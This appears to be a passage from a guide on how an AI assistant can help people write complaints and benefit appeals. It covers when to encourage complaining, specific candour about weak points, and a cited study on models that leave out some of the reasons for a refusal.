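Where complaining is free and safe, the assistant should lean towards letting people try. It should be more cautious where losing could cost them money, such as a court fee, the other side's legal costs or part of an existing disability award, because false hope can then leave them worse off than if they had done nothing.

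Candour also works better when it is specific. If the assistant says, "You have no medical evidence that the mould caused his cough, so leave that out unless his doctor confirms it," the tenant learns what is missing and how she might get it, which she would not learn from "You have a weak case." The assistant should give its reasons and the deadline together, so that someone who disagrees still has time to ask an adviser.

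### Keeping a letter short without losing a point

A short letter can fail because it leaves out something essential. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) examines this problem in explanations of refused requests, including applications for food assistance, public housing and student aid in the United States. In one example, a family had too much in savings to qualify for public housing and also owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough for a refusal. A small model explained only the savings limit, which was true, but a family that reduced its savings and reapplied would be refused again.

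Arunkumar tested 20 models on refusals like this to see whether changing the facts each model mentioned could reverse the decision. The five commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, passed in 92% to 99% of cases with more than one reason for refusal. The weakest open model passed in 23%. Even models that reasoned before answering often failed when there were four or more independent reasons. Telling models to list every reason helped most of those that had room to improve.

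Before shortening an appeal, an assistant should list every reason for the refusal and make sure the letter answers each one. If an agency refuses a benefit because the claimant's income is too high and because she missed an interview, an appeal that addresses only her income cannot succeed, however well it is written. The assistant can safely cut a third argument for the same point, but it should keep the only sentence about the interview.

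Some points also have to be raised early. An ombudsman normally considers only what the organisation has had a chance to answer, and an appeal court may refuse to hear an argument that nobody made in the lower court. The tenant's letter therefore asks for compensation for the bedroom as well as the £140. If there is damp in the hallway too, she should add a line about it now, even if that makes the letter run onto a second page.
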